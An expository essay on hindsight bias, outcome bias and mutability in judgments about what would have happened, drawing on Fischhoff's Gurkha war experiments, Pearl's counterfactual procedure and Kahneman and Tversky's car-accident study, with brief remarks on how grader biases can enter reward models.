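# Hindsight and outcome bias in human judgments of counterfactual claims

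## What it takes to judge a claim about what would have happened

Hindsight bias and outcome bias are errors people make in judging the past because they know how it turned out. People with hindsight bias overestimate how likely or foreseeable an event was. People with outcome bias rate a decision by its result, even when the result adds nothing relevant to what they already know about the decision. Psychologists have documented both biases mostly by asking people to judge past events and other people's choices.

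Knowing the actual outcome also gets in the way when people judge counterfactual questions, which are questions about what would have happened if some past event had been different. Examples include whether a patient would have lived without an operation and whether a company would have survived under another manager. Nobody knows the alternative outcome, but the people judging the question usually know what actually happened.

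A counterfactual question differs from a request for a prediction, even when the wording is nearly the same. Gerstenberg (2022), in *What would have happened?*, showed people clips of two colliding balls and a gate. For some questions, people judged whether one ball would go through the gate if the other were absent, and for others, whether it would have gone through. A block in front of the gate sometimes moved, and the two sets of answers differed. A computer model that ran noisy physical simulations of the scene matched both sets well, which fits the idea that people answer by mental simulation, or imagining the events. They seem to do this competently with balls and gates.

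### Why nobody sees the answer

Nobody can observe the same case both with and without a treatment. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. If a ten-year-old spends a year on a new arithmetic course and then sits a test, nobody can observe the score she would have got after spending that year on the standard course. Even with a light switch, which anyone can flick to compare on and off, the comparison depends on the room otherwise staying the same between the two moments. If the light had already been flickering by itself, the comparison would be unreliable.

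Holland describes two ways around the problem. A scientist can assume that a piece of equipment behaves today as it did yesterday, and compare results from the two days. A statistician can give one treatment to some people and another to others, and estimate the average difference in outcomes. Both methods rely on assumptions that nobody can fully test. The statistician's method also estimates only an average effect, so a trial may show that an operation saves lives on average without settling whether it caused a particular man's death.

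Most counterfactual questions that people care about have no recorded answer to check against. Someone who wants to mark an answer right or wrong has to rely on a judge's opinion of whether it seems right. When the answers come from an AI system, the judge is a grader, which is a person or a model that scores the system's answers or chooses between them.

Graders' opinions have wider effects when developers use them to train AI systems. In preference training, an AI system writes two or more answers to the same question and a grader picks the best one. Developers collect many such choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model scores each answer to a question, and the difference between two answers' scores usually determines the predicted odds that a grader would prefer one to the other. The developers then adjust the original system so that its answers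 score higher. This procedure tests answers against the facts only to the extent that graders checked them. A grader can look up a sum or a date but has only judgment to go on for a counterfactual question, so the reward model can end up treating a bias that many graders share as a sign of quality.

### What a correct answer looks like

Edgington (2008) argues in *Counterfactuals* that a counterfactual judgment is a judgment about one thing under the supposition of another, rather than a plain factual claim. One might therefore doubt that there is anything for it to be correct about. Some counterfactual judgments are still better than others, because their degree of confidence fits the evidence.

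Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, sets out a three-step procedure for judging what would have happened. The first step, abduction, is to update beliefs about the background situation in light of what actually happened. The second, action, is to make the supposed change while disturbing as little else as possible. The third, prediction, is to work out the result from the updated background.

Suppose a hospital treats equal numbers of strong and weak patients, who look alike on admission. Strong patients survive 90% of the time with surgery and 80% without it. Weak patients survive 50% of the time with surgery and 20% without it. A man has the surgery and dies. Would he have lived without it?

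Before the operation, his chance of surviving without surgery was 50%, halfway between 80% and 20%. The death changes this, because strong patients seldom die after surgery and weak ones often do. The arithmetic is easiest with 100 patients who all have the operation:

| | Strong | Weak | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Die after surgery | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Of these, would have lived without surgery | 4 | 5 | 9 |

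Five of the thirty dead were strong, so the update lowers the chance that this man was strong from 1/2 to 1/6. The change removes the surgery but keeps his type the same. The prediction is then 1/6 × 80% + 5/6 × 20% = 30%.

Of the 30 patients who died after the operation, 21 would also have died without it. Concluding that this man would have lived without surgery is therefore probably wrong, even though the operation is the obvious thing to blame. Keeping the estimate at 50% is also an error, because it treats him as a new admission and leaves out his death, the most informative fact about him. The outcome is legitimate evidence, and it would have been if he had survived, since 41 of the 70 survivors, or about 59%, would also have lived without surgery. Combining the two groups gives 50% again, so the earlier estimate was right for a patient whose outcome was not yet known.

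The 30% figure assumes that, among patients of the same type, surviving surgery is independent of surviving without it. A strong man who died after surgery, for example, must have been as likely as any other strong man to survive without it. Real illness may not work like that. If a hidden infection would have killed all thirty of these patients with or without the operation, the right answer is 0%. If the deaths instead came from something peculiar to surgery, such as a bad reaction to the anaesthetic, the answer could be higher than 30%. It could not exceed 50%, because the survival figures imply that at most 5 of the strong patients and 10 of the weak ones could have lived, which is 15 of the 30. Without the assumption, we can conclude from the figures only that the chance that the patient would have lived is between 0% and 50%.

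In an example from Pearl, a player guesses the fall of a fair coin and wins a dollar. Either guess had an even chance beforehand, but the winner now knows that the other guess would have lost, because the coin would have fallen the same way. According to *What is a counterfactual?*, an elementary introduction on the forum LessWrong, counterfactual questions like this are harder than questions about what an action does in general because one has to know which random elements stay the same when the rest changes.

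How much the update matters depends on how the causes are related and exactly what evidence is available. In another of Pearl's examples, one fair coin decides whether a room contains oxygen, a second decides whether someone strikes a match, and a fire needs both. Beforehand, the chance that striking a match would start a fire is 1/2. If someone learns only that there is no fire, this rules out one of four equally likely combinations. Oxygen is present in just one of the remaining three, so the chance that a match would have started a fire drops to 1/3. If a single coin had decided both, the chance would drop to zero. In the two-coin case, if the person also knows that nobody struck a match, that already explains the absence of fire, so the chance returns to 1/2.

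AI systems can miss this step too. Driving world models generate video of what a car's camera would record along a given path, and developers have presented several of them as able to show what would have happened. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out that such a model normally receives the opening of a recorded drive and an alternative path, but not the rest of the recording. In one recorded drive, a red car pulled out of a side street. When asked for the same drive with faster acceleration, the model generated a plausible street, but the red car never properly appeared. Because a real drive can't be repeated with only the car's path changed, the researchers ran the same simulated world twice, once with each path. Two models' predictions failed to match the second run, but came much closer when the researchers gave the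 models evidence from the full recording of the first. The test covers only short stretches in which other road users do not react to the change.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested language models with short computer programs that contained a hidden number. The model was given the code, one input and the resulting output, and had to work out what a different input would have produced with the hidden number unchanged. Accuracy was 25–40% lower than when the researchers revealed the number. That figure, from models such as o4-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet, is now out of date, but the method will stay useful for longer because the answer can be checked by running the program instead of relying on a grader's opinion. Often several hidden numbers fit what the model was shown, and then the correct answer is a set of possible outputs. Similarly, the evidence about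 the dead patient narrows down what he was like without settling it.

### Hindsight bias, outcome bias and mutability

Hindsight bias concerns how likely an event seemed beforehand. In the hospital's figures, an unsorted patient had a 30% chance of dying after surgery (the match with the earlier 30% is a coincidence). That is a foresight estimate, a probability someone gives without outcome knowledge, or knowledge of how things turned out. A relative who learns of the death and then insists that the risk was plainly 60% all along has overestimated it. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) distinguishes three forms: misremembering one's own earlier forecast, believing that the event had to happen, and believing that one could have foreseen it. To test for the bias, researchers either ask the same people before and after the event, or tell only one of two groups the outcome and ask that group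 to answer as if it did not know.

Outcome bias affects judgments of how good a decision was. *Looking back on the London Olympics* (Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) illustrates how it differs from hindsight bias with a risky operation that ends in death. Exaggerating how foreseeable the death was is hindsight bias, while thinking worse of the decision to operate, or of the surgeon's competence, because the patient died is outcome bias. In the hospital above, surgery raises the overall chance of survival from 50% to 70% and helps both types of patient, so the decision to operate was sound even if the patient died.

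That verdict holds only because the judge knows everything relevant that the surgeon knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, note that if the surgeon may have had private information, a bad result is some evidence that the information was bad too, and that it is reasonable to hold an inquiry after a space-shuttle accident and not after a safe landing. Results can also teach a judge about the odds, as when cards drawn from an unfamiliar deck show something about its make-up. Draws from an ordinary deck, with each card put back, show nothing new. Baron and Hershey therefore speak of bias only after ruling out both possibilities by giving the judge all the probabilities that the decision-maker had.

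The two biases can work together, since a death that looks foreseeable makes the choice to operate look reckless. It is less clear whether they usually do. Blank and colleagues surveyed 282 people in Britain and Germany about two weeks after the 2012 Olympics. People rated the decision to hold the Games in London more highly if they thought the Games had gone well and, separately, if they thought a good result had been foreseeable. There was no sign that thinking the Games had gone well raised ratings of the decision by making a good result seem more foreseeable. But the researchers could not experimentally vary the outcome, and general goodwill towards London could have raised several of the ratings at once.

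Hedden raises a deeper objection in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, arguing that learning what happened should often make people think that the earlier evidence pointed that way. Evidence is more often accurate than misleading, and a later judge rarely has all of it, so the outcome is a clue to what the rest showed. Even a judge who has all the evidence may be unsure how strongly it supports a conclusion. Hedden imagines someone who half-remembers a statistical formula and cannot tell whether a chemical causes cancer in 99.9% of exposed people or 0.1%. Learning that one exposed person developed cancer should make the higher figure seem more likely. Hedden concedes that people can shift their estimates further than this reasoning justifies, and only that excess is a bias. Some experiments do find an excess. Baron and Hershey note that in the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 study, people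 who knew the outcome overestimated the probabilities that others with otherwise identical information would give. The error could be measured because those others had given their own estimates.

Roese and Vohs suggest as a rule of thumb that people use hindsight freely for present and future choices but distrust it when judging the past. This works well for judging the surgeon's decision. It would be misleading for a counterfactual question, which is about the past but still has to be answered using the outcome. The man's death should leave the 30% estimate of surgical risk unchanged but lower his chance without surgery from 50% to 30%.

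Mutability is how readily people imagine a feature of an event having been different, so it governs which alternatives come to mind. The concept is part of norm theory, an account of how an event calls up the alternatives that people compare it with (Kahneman and Miller, 1986). According to the theory, people construct those alternatives after the event, partly from memory and partly by invention, keeping some features fixed and varying others. They change exceptional features more readily than routine ones. An event feels abnormal when different endings come easily to mind, and inevitable when none do.

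This ease does not measure probability. Kahneman and Miller describe a diner who sees a stranger taste the soup and wince. If a second guest then stifles a cry over soup from the same tureen, the diner is not surprised, even though he may never have predicted it, because he remembers the first incident and it makes sense of the second. In the hospital case, having an operation is unusual for the man, while his constitution is normal for him. Norm theory therefore suggests that people will more readily imagine him without the surgery than without the weakness, although five out of six of the patients who died were weak.

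## The Gurkha war experiment and hindsight bias

In 1814 the British in India went to war with the Gurkhas of Nepal, who had been raiding across the northern frontier of Bengal. Few students in Israel in the 1970s knew how the war had ended, so Baruch Fischhoff could give them different endings and see how their judgments changed. His experiments, published as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), started research on hindsight bias.

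The students read a passage of about 150 words from a history book. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the terrain suited their raids. The older British commanders were used to the plains, where the enemy ran from a firm attack. In the mountains, these commanders had trouble even finding the enemy, their troops suffered from heat and cold, and the officers learned caution only after several defeats. The passage stopped before the end of the war.

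The students then divided 100% between four possible outcomes, according to how likely each had been in the light of the passage. One group read the passage alone and so gave foresight estimates. Four other groups read an extra sentence reporting one of the outcomes as what had really happened. The British in fact won, so three of these four groups read something false. Fischhoff handed out the versions at random. These are the averages for 100 English-speaking students in Jerusalem, with 20 in each group:

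| Outcome | Estimate with no outcome reported | Estimate when this outcome was reported | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% | 23.4 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 17.1 |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 15.7 |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 14.7 |

Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using this story, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and the cases of two psychotherapy patients. Each run had four possible outcomes, giving 24 comparisons. In all 24, students who had read that an outcome happened thought it had been more likely than students who had not. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points and the smallest was 3.6. The largest, for the British victory, was 23.4 points, more than twice the average.

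Only about 2% of the students who had read an outcome gave it a probability of 100%, and most still thought the war could have gone another way.

Fischhoff also asked students to rate how relevant each fact in the passage had been to the result, on a seven-point scale. Among those who read the story in Hebrew, students given no ending rated the fact that the officers had learned caution late at 4.28 on average. Those who read of a British victory rated it at 5.78, and those who read of a Gurkha victory at 4.11. Ratings for the trouble the British had in finding the enemy followed the same pattern, at 4.39, 5.72 and 3.72, although it is hard to see how that would help explain a British victory. Students given different endings disagreed about which facts had mattered as well as about the odds.

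### Answering as if one did not know

In Experiment 2, Fischhoff gave 80 new students the same stories with endings attached and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing what happened. If they could set the ending aside, their estimates should have matched those of the earlier students who never saw one. Instead, their average estimate for the reported outcome was higher in 13 of 16 cases, by 9.2 points on average. The instruction to ignore the outcome made little difference, since the gap without it was 10.8 points.

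The Gurkha story, however, barely shows this. Students who were told that the British won, and tried to ignore it, put the chance of a British victory at 29.8%, against 29.4% for students who had read no ending. Students told of a Gurkha victory or a stalemate without a settlement gave those outcomes slightly lower chances than the uninformed students did. The average of 9.2 points comes mostly from the other three stories. Fischhoff could find no explanation for the weak result except chance.

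In Experiment 3, another 94 students guessed how students elsewhere, who had not known the outcome, had answered. Those who had read no ending came within 3.5 points, on average, of the uninformed students' actual answers. Those who had read an ending guessed higher for the reported outcome in 14 of 16 cases, by 8.7 points on average. This time the Gurkha story showed a clear effect for some endings. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won guessed that others had given a Gurkha victory a 42.6% chance, while those who had read no ending guessed 24.5%.

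*I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) compared people with their own earlier forecasts, which neither of those experiments did. Israeli students put probabilities on 15 possible results of President Nixon's 1972 visit to China, such as his meeting Mao at least once, and on another 15 for his visit to the Soviet Union. Between two weeks and several months after each trip, the students had to recall their numbers or work out what they would have said. About three-quarters of them mostly overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. Only 57% mostly understated the probabilities they had given to events that had not happened. Overstatement was also more common after a gap of months (84% of students) than after two weeks (67%).

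### Replications and effect sizes

In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated Experiment 2 with 890 people and found the bias, with an average effect size of d = 0.60. Here, d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.60 means that about 73% of people who know the outcome give it a higher probability than the average person who doesn't. In Fischhoff's first experiment, the share was slightly over 70%. Chen's team also repeated an experiment from *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (Slovic and Fischhoff, 1977), which asked about future results, and found a smaller effect of d = 0.40.

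A Brazilian team also repeated Experiment 2, with 431 people, in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study* (Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo, 2025). They found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. When they pooled all the comparisons, the effect was in the usual direction but tiny (d = 0.12). The replication atlas of FORRT, a network that promotes open research, lists a second failed replication, by Pinto (2024). It may not be independent evidence, because it also looked at depressive symptoms and its null result appears in almost the same words as the Brazilian team's. Nobody has explained why the results differ so much, but Fischhoff's own Gurkha figures suggest that the choice of story matters.

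Hindsight bias is modest across the wider literature. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it more probable, or a d of about 0.35 for groups of equal size. The effect varied with people's familiarity with the task. It could be unusually large for almanac questions, such as the height of a famous tower, so averages that include many of these may overstate the bias in judgments of events.

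Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that later studies found the bias in many kinds of laboratory and real settings, and that other disciplines have linked it to problems in fields such as patent evaluation and safety engineering. The review is a personal selection of studies, not a tally of how many found the bias and how many did not, so it does not establish how large the effect usually is. The evidence as a whole indicates that the bias is real and that its size depends heavily on the material.

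### Why knowing the outcome changes the estimate

Fischhoff's preferred explanation was that as soon as people learn an outcome, they fit it into what they already know and reinterpret that knowledge to match. An earlier account of the experiments, *Hindsight* (1974), gives the example of Carl Bowles, a model prisoner serving a life sentence in Oregon who ran away when the prison let him out on an overnight pass. A local newspaper then declared that his record, "as we read it now", showed that he could not be trusted. If he had come back, his good behaviour in prison would have looked like a sound reason for the pass. Because this reinterpretation feels like ordinary understanding, people may not notice they have done it, which would explain why Fischhoff's students could not undo it on request.

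Later research separates several processes that could produce the same shift, including changes in memory. Roese and Vohs describe how new information strengthens memories that agree with it and leaves the others dormant. In a study by Carli, people read about a romantic encounter, and some read a version that ended in rape. A week later, those readers misremembered earlier details in ways that fitted the ending. Fading memory probably explains more of the Nixon results than of the Gurkha results, because the Gurkha students had only just read the passage.

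Another process is sense-making, or building a causal story, and a better story produces a stronger bias. A surprising outcome can also increase the bias, but only if people find an explanation that removes the surprise. Roese and Vohs cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes's argument that people looking ahead can see that many causes might lead to many outcomes, but when they look back they have one outcome to explain and tend to simplify the causes too. Fischhoff compared this to solving a maze backwards, which hides the places where someone coming from the entrance could have got lost.

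The third is ease of explanation. In several experiments that Roese and Vohs review, people who had to think of ten ways events could have turned out differently showed more hindsight bias than those who had to think of two. Finding ten was hard, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives had been unlikely. The effect disappeared when the researchers led people to blame the difficulty on something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room.

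Motives also affect hindsight bias. People who fail often insist that they could not have seen it coming, which protects them from blame. Given this variety of influences, Blank, Musch and Pohl conclude in *Hindsight Bias: On Being Wise After the Event* (2007) that no single theory explains all the findings.

Some of the shift may be a side effect of useful learning. In *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025) set out to replicate a finding of this kind. According to their summary, people in the original study estimated values for a set of objects and then learned the true values of other, similar objects. Their memories of their old estimates moved towards the truth, and their estimates for new objects also improved.

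### Could the shift be reasonable?

Fischhoff allowed that an outcome can justify a higher estimate. Suppose a judge knows of four wars just like this one, two of which the Gurkhas won. On hearing that they also won a fifth, the judge can properly raise the chance of a Gurkha victory above 50%. Fischhoff and Beyth make the same point with an urn of red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back before the next draw, and gets two of each colour. If every mixture was equally likely at the start, the chance of blue is 50% before the fifth draw. If the fifth ball is blue, the chance of blue on the next draw rises to 4/7, or about 57%.

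How much an estimate should rise depends on how much evidence supported it. By the same arithmetic, a rise from about 34% to 57% would be roughly right for someone whose first estimate rested on no more evidence than two earlier wars would provide. With evidence from fifty earlier wars, the estimate should rise only to 35%. Nobody knows which case better describes a student who has read 150 words about Nepal, so Experiment 1 alone can't show that the students overreacted. Most of the endings were false, but that doesn't matter here because the students had no reason to doubt them.

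This leaves room for Hedden's defence of hindsight bias. The students had all the evidence in the passage, but they could easily have been unsure how strongly it pointed to any outcome, in which case the ending was a clue to its strength. *Hindsight Evidence*, a legal essay, offers a test for how strong such clues are in court. An outcome supports one side to the extent that the facts alleged by that side were more likely to produce it than the facts alleged by the other.

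Fischhoff and Beyth were aware of the problem. They turned to whether people notice the change in their own judgments, because errors about this are easier to establish. In a reply to Hedden, *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* (2024), the philosopher Mikkel Gerken argues that psychologists have often recognised Hedden's points and designed their studies around them. Experiment 2 fits that description. The students had to say what they would have answered without the ending, and a comparable group had actually answered without it, so their error could be measured whatever the passage really supported. Their estimates were 9.2 points too high. In Experiment 3, their estimates of other people's answers were wrong by a similar amount.

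These were errors, but sensible reasoning can lead to errors. Hedden extends his argument to beliefs about what other people thought. If people's confidence roughly follows their evidence, then learning that something happened is a reason to think that others had expected it. The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues in *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, a LessWrong post, that the same applies to people's own past opinions, provided they are unsure what they thought and trust their own judgment. A reader of the post objected that the probability someone assigned in the past is fixed and can't depend on later news. That is true, but a person can still be unsure what the probability was and treat the news as evidence about it.

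Suppose a student thinks she would have given an outcome either 10% or 40%, and can't tell which. Her best guess is 25%. She also believes her estimates are well calibrated, meaning that outcomes she rates at 40% happen four times as often as those she rates at 10%. If she learns that this outcome happened, the odds are four to one that she would have said 40%, and her best guess about her own answer should rise to 34%. This 9-point rise is almost exactly the average in Experiment 2. The defence therefore works if students were about this unsure of their own reading of a short passage they had just seen. That is a lot of uncertainty, though not an absurd amount for an unfamiliar war.

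The experiment's design also helps excuse the students' error. In ordinary life, the outcomes people expect happen more often than the ones they don't, so an outcome is some guide to what people expected. Fischhoff assigned the endings at random, which removed that connection without the students knowing.

The Nixon study does not have this weakness, because the events were real and each student's forecasts were on record. Well-calibrated people who reconstruct their old forecasts sensibly will overstate some and understate others, and for events that happened the errors should roughly cancel out. Instead, about three-quarters of the students overstated their forecasts for these events on balance. This is better evidence of a real excess than Experiments 2 and 3 provide. Still, the study covers only two trips, and only about half of the original students were in class for the second questionnaire,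 although some of the others replied by post. A run of events that surprised these students could also have produced some of the pattern.

### From "likely" to "would have happened anyway"

An outcome can be likely only because some earlier event took place. Bowles's escape may have been close to certain once he had his pass, but if the warden had refused it, Bowles would probably have spent the night in his cell. Someone who has come to see an outcome as likely may mistakenly infer that it would have happened even if the earlier event had been different.

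It is safer to infer that an outcome would have happened anyway if it looked likely before anyone knew whether the supposed cause would be present. Suppose a general tosses a fair coin to decide whether to attack, and victory is 90% likely before the toss. Even if attacking made victory certain, victory would have to be at least 80% likely without the attack. If victory is only 57% likely before the toss, its probability without the attack could be as low as 14%. A moderately high probability before the toss therefore gives very little support to the claim that victory would have happened anyway. The actual result may also carry information about the background conditions, as it did for the patient who died after surgery.

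People may still make the inference. Researchers measure the feeling that an event had to happen by asking whether people agree with statements such as "Under the given circumstances, no different outcome was possible", an example that Roese and Vohs quote. Someone can accept that statement about Bowles and still think he escaped only because of the pass, since the pass was one of the circumstances. But people could easily forget this qualification and think he would have escaped whatever the warden did. Fischhoff's experiments do not show how often this happens. He asked how likely a British victory had been, but never whether the British would still have won with younger commanders or in milder weather. Any effect on answers to counterfactual questions has to be inferred from his results.

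Hindsight may not always lead people to judge that an outcome would have happened anyway. Roese and Olson (1996), in *Counterfactuals, causal attributions and the hindsight bias*, gave reason to doubt that thinking about how things could have been different weakens hindsight bias, even though it brings other outcomes to mind. Roese and Vohs cite their work among several studies in which "if only" thoughts strengthened the bias. The effect depends on whether the thought includes a cause. Thinking that an athlete could have won a match makes her defeat look less inevitable, but thinking that she would have won if she had trained harder explains the defeat, and an outcome with a satisfying explanation looks as though it could have been foreseen. Petrocelli and colleagues (2012) likewise suggest that counterfactual thinking can increase the bias because it brings people's causal explanations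 to mind.

A person can therefore believe both that a defeat was predictable and that it was avoidable. Their answer to a counterfactual question will depend on what they have decided caused the defeat. For example, a coach who blames an athlete's loss on her training may be sure that she would have won with more training but still lost with a different racket.

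## Mr Jones's car accident and the changes people imagine

When people wish an accident had not happened, they tend to imagine changing the same few things about the past, though they could change almost anything. To find the pattern, Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, told Canadian students about a fatal car crash and asked them to guess how the victim's family would finish the thought "If only...".

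Mr Jones, a 47-year-old bank executive with three children, was driving home from work when the lights at a major junction turned amber. He braked hard, as he often did, although he could easily have gone through. When the lights changed and he started to cross, a truck driven at top speed by a teenage boy on drugs hit his car and killed him.

Sixty-two students read a "route" version, in which Mr Jones left work at the usual time but took the shore road to enjoy the view on an exceptionally clear day. Another 61 read a "time" version, in which he left early to do some chores for his sick wife but drove home by his regular route. Both versions mentioned that he sometimes left early and sometimes took the shore road, so every student knew that either could have been different. These are the changes the students wrote down first:

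| What the student changed | Time version | Route version |
|---|---|---|
| The route | 8 | 33 |
| The time he left work | 16 | 2 |
| What he did at the amber light | 19 | 14 |
| The boy being there | 18 | 13 |
| Something else | 1 | 3 |

The columns add up to 62 and 65, but the groups had 61 and 62 students. The totals match if the "something else" row is left out, so the discrepancy may come from how the researchers counted those few answers. It is too small to affect the pattern.

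Thirty-three students changed the route when it was unusual, but only 8 when it was normal. Of the 59 students who changed either the route or the time, 49 (83%) restored what was normal for Mr Jones. This preference was much stronger in the route version (33 of 35) than in the time version (16 of 24). In the time version, more students changed what he did at the light, or removed the boy, than changed his unusually early departure. Braking at amber was one of Mr Jones's habits, so about a quarter of all the students changed something that was routine for him.

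Kahneman and Tversky compare these changes to cross-country skiing. Exceptional events are peaks and normal ones are valleys, and it is easier to go down than up. A downhill change removes something surprising from the story, an uphill change adds something surprising, and a horizontal change replaces one arbitrary detail with another that is just as likely. No student made a horizontal change, such as writing that Mr Jones would have got through safely if he had reached the junction two or three seconds earlier. It was an extraordinary coincidence that the two vehicles met at that moment, so people evidently do not undo an accident by removing its least likely condition.

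Surprisingly few students also removed the boy, whose driving was the obvious cause of the crash. Kahneman and Tversky explain this by a "focus rule", which is that people usually change something about whoever they are paying attention to. To test it, they wrote a new ending in which the boy, now called Tom, quarrelled with his father, grabbed the car keys from a table and drove off. Of the students who completed the thought for Tom's relatives, 68% removed him from the scene, mostly by keeping the keys off the table. Only 28% of those who answered for Mr Jones's relatives mentioned Tom at all. The two families could therefore agree on every fact about the crash and still give quite different accounts of what would have prevented it.

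### Judging by how easily a story runs

According to the simulation heuristic, people judge how likely an outcome is by running events through a mental model and noticing how easily the model reaches that outcome. Kahneman and Tversky thought that people use the same process to make predictions, answer counterfactual questions and decide what caused what. For example, someone can test whether a remark caused a couple's quarrel by imagining the events without the remark and seeing whether the couple still quarrel.

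The instructions for such a run are often ambiguous. Suppose someone asks what would follow if civil war broke out in Saudi Arabia. One could add the war and change as little else as possible, or adjust the whole picture of the country until the war is unsurprising and then see what happens. The government would be much weaker in the second case, so the answers may differ. Pearl's three-step procedure makes the smaller change, but people answering a question in ordinary language may do either.

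Kahneman and Tversky also predicted, but did not test, that people would mistakenly favour outcomes reached by one plausible story over outcomes that could come about in many unlikely ways. For example, a company might have a 20% chance of failing because its main customer leaves, and a 1% chance of failing from each of forty other mishaps, only one of which can happen. Together, the mishaps are twice as likely to ruin the company as the loss of the customer, but none of them makes a convincing story. People may therefore be too confident that the company would have survived if the customer had stayed.

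Similarly, if a plan has ten steps and each has an independent 95% chance of success, the whole plan works only about 60% of the time. Every step looks safe, so it is easy to believe that an abandoned plan would have succeeded.

Norm theory offers a reason to expect this error. Kahneman and Miller measure how normal something is by how readily it comes to mind, compared with the alternative that comes to mind most readily. The probabilities of grouped possibilities add up, but the group is only as normal as its most normal member. A man is more likely to be 5 feet 10 inches tall to the nearest inch than 175 centimetres to the nearest centimetre, because an inch covers a wider range, but the first height is no more normal than the second. Someone who judged probability by normality would therefore overlook the forty mishaps.

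Some evidence points the other way. Kutscher and Feldman (2018) report in *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* that experiments by Miller, Turnbull and McFarland found that a chance event seems more normal when it could have happened in more ways, even if its overall probability is the same. Those experiments were about how suspicious or normal an event seemed, which may differ from how likely people would say it was.

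### Regret, money and likelihood

In norm theory, Kahneman and Miller extend the findings about Mr Jones, suggesting that people change effects more readily than causes. They gave people a list of weightlifters in which one entry broke the pattern, and asked them to correct it. Of those who changed one number, 86% changed the weight lifted rather than the athlete's body weight. People also prefer to imagine improvements. When asked how a card game could have ended differently, most strengthened the losing hand instead of weakening the winning one.

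The theory's best-known prediction is that a bad event should upset people more if they can easily imagine it turning out better. Kahneman and Miller described two men who had similar accidents, one on his regular route home and the other on a route he took only for a change of scenery. Of 92 people, 82% thought the second man would be more upset. This is now known as the exceptionality effect. Kutscher and Feldman put the same question to 342 Americans, and 81% agreed. They also repeated a question about two drivers robbed by hitch-hikers, and 92% said the driver who almost never picked people up would feel more regret, compared with 88% in the original.

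Such large majorities exaggerate the effect, because setting the two men side by side draws attention to the only difference between them. Fillon, Kutscher and Feldman (2020) combined 48 studies in *Impact of past behavior normality*. The average effect was g = 1.98 when people compared an exception with a routine directly, and 0.60 when they judged only one of them (g is a version of d corrected for small samples). The smaller figure better reflects ordinary life, where people seldom see two matching accidents. In the studies where people judged only one case, the effect was 0.66 on regret and other feelings and 0.39 on counterfactual thoughts, though the latter figure came from only five experiments. The results varied widely, but the researchers found no clear sign that publication bias had produced the effect.

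The effect on compensation is less certain. In a 1986 experiment by Miller and McFarland, people recommended over $100,000 more compensation for a man shot during a robbery if he was in a shop he did not normally use. Kutscher and Feldman ran two replications, each with 342 people, and found almost no difference in compensation (d = 0.09 and 0.05). People did expect the victim to feel more regret if he was not in his usual shop (d = 0.50 and 0.56). The original story was unpublished, so the replications used a reconstruction, and missing details may have affected the results.

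Exceptional circumstances seem to have little effect on how likely people think the accident was. Miller and McFarland's participants judged the chance of being shot to be equally low in both shops. Kutscher and Feldman asked how far each of the two car accidents was "just a random coincidence", and the average ratings were 5.74 and 5.67 on a seven-point scale. Two-thirds said the man on the unusual route was less lucky, but they had to pick one of the two and may have been thinking of how he would feel.

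A near miss, however, may make the accident that did not happen seem more probable than the one that did. Xie and Beck (2022), in *The Bidirectional Relation Between Counterfactual Thinking and Closeness, Controllability, and Exceptionality*, describe research by Karl Teigen in which an icicle hit one of two people walking along a path. Looking back, people often thought that the unhurt walker had been more likely to be hit.

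Neither kind of study settles whether mutability changes what people believe would have happened. To find out, researchers would have to ask participants whether the man who took the scenic route would have avoided the accident on his regular one, and compare their answers with those about a man who took his regular route instead of the scenic one. Fillon and colleagues sort the outcomes in their studies into feelings, counterfactual thoughts, self-blame, compensation and punishment. The measures of counterfactual thoughts come closest to testing this belief, but they include counts of how many alternatives people listed, and someone can list an alternative without believing it would have made a difference.

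### When the easy change makes no difference

Nearly every change the students suggested would probably have saved Mr Jones, because the collision depended on precise timing. A different route, an earlier departure or a decision not to brake would each have prevented it, and arriving two seconds earlier or later might have been enough. The students' preference for normal events determined which of many true claims they thought of, and they had little chance in this story to endorse a false one.

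Xie and Beck describe an experiment with a different story, in which several events delayed a man's journey home, including a stop for a drink and a flock of sheep on the road. He arrived to find that his wife had just died of a heart attack. When people imagined how he could have saved her, they mostly removed things he had controlled, such as the stop for a drink.

Suppose the drink delayed him ten minutes and the sheep twenty, and his wife died fifteen minutes before he got home. Without the drink he would still have arrived five minutes too late, but without the sheep he would have arrived five minutes before she died. So "he would have got home in time if he hadn't stopped for a drink" is false, even though the drink is easier to change and perhaps the better lesson for next time.

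How easily people can imagine a different outcome can also be a good clue to how close it was. Kahneman and Tversky asked students about Mr Crane and Mr Tees, who shared a car to the airport, got stuck in traffic and arrived 30 minutes after both their flights were due to leave. Mr Crane's flight had left on time, while Mr Tees's had left only five minutes before they arrived. Almost all (96%) thought Mr Tees would be more upset, although both men had expected to miss their planes. With ten minutes less traffic, Mr Tees might well have caught his flight, while Mr Crane would still have been 20 minutes late. It is easier to imagine Mr Tees catching his plane because less would have had to change, whereas Mr Jones's shore road was easy to imagine changing merely because he seldom took it.

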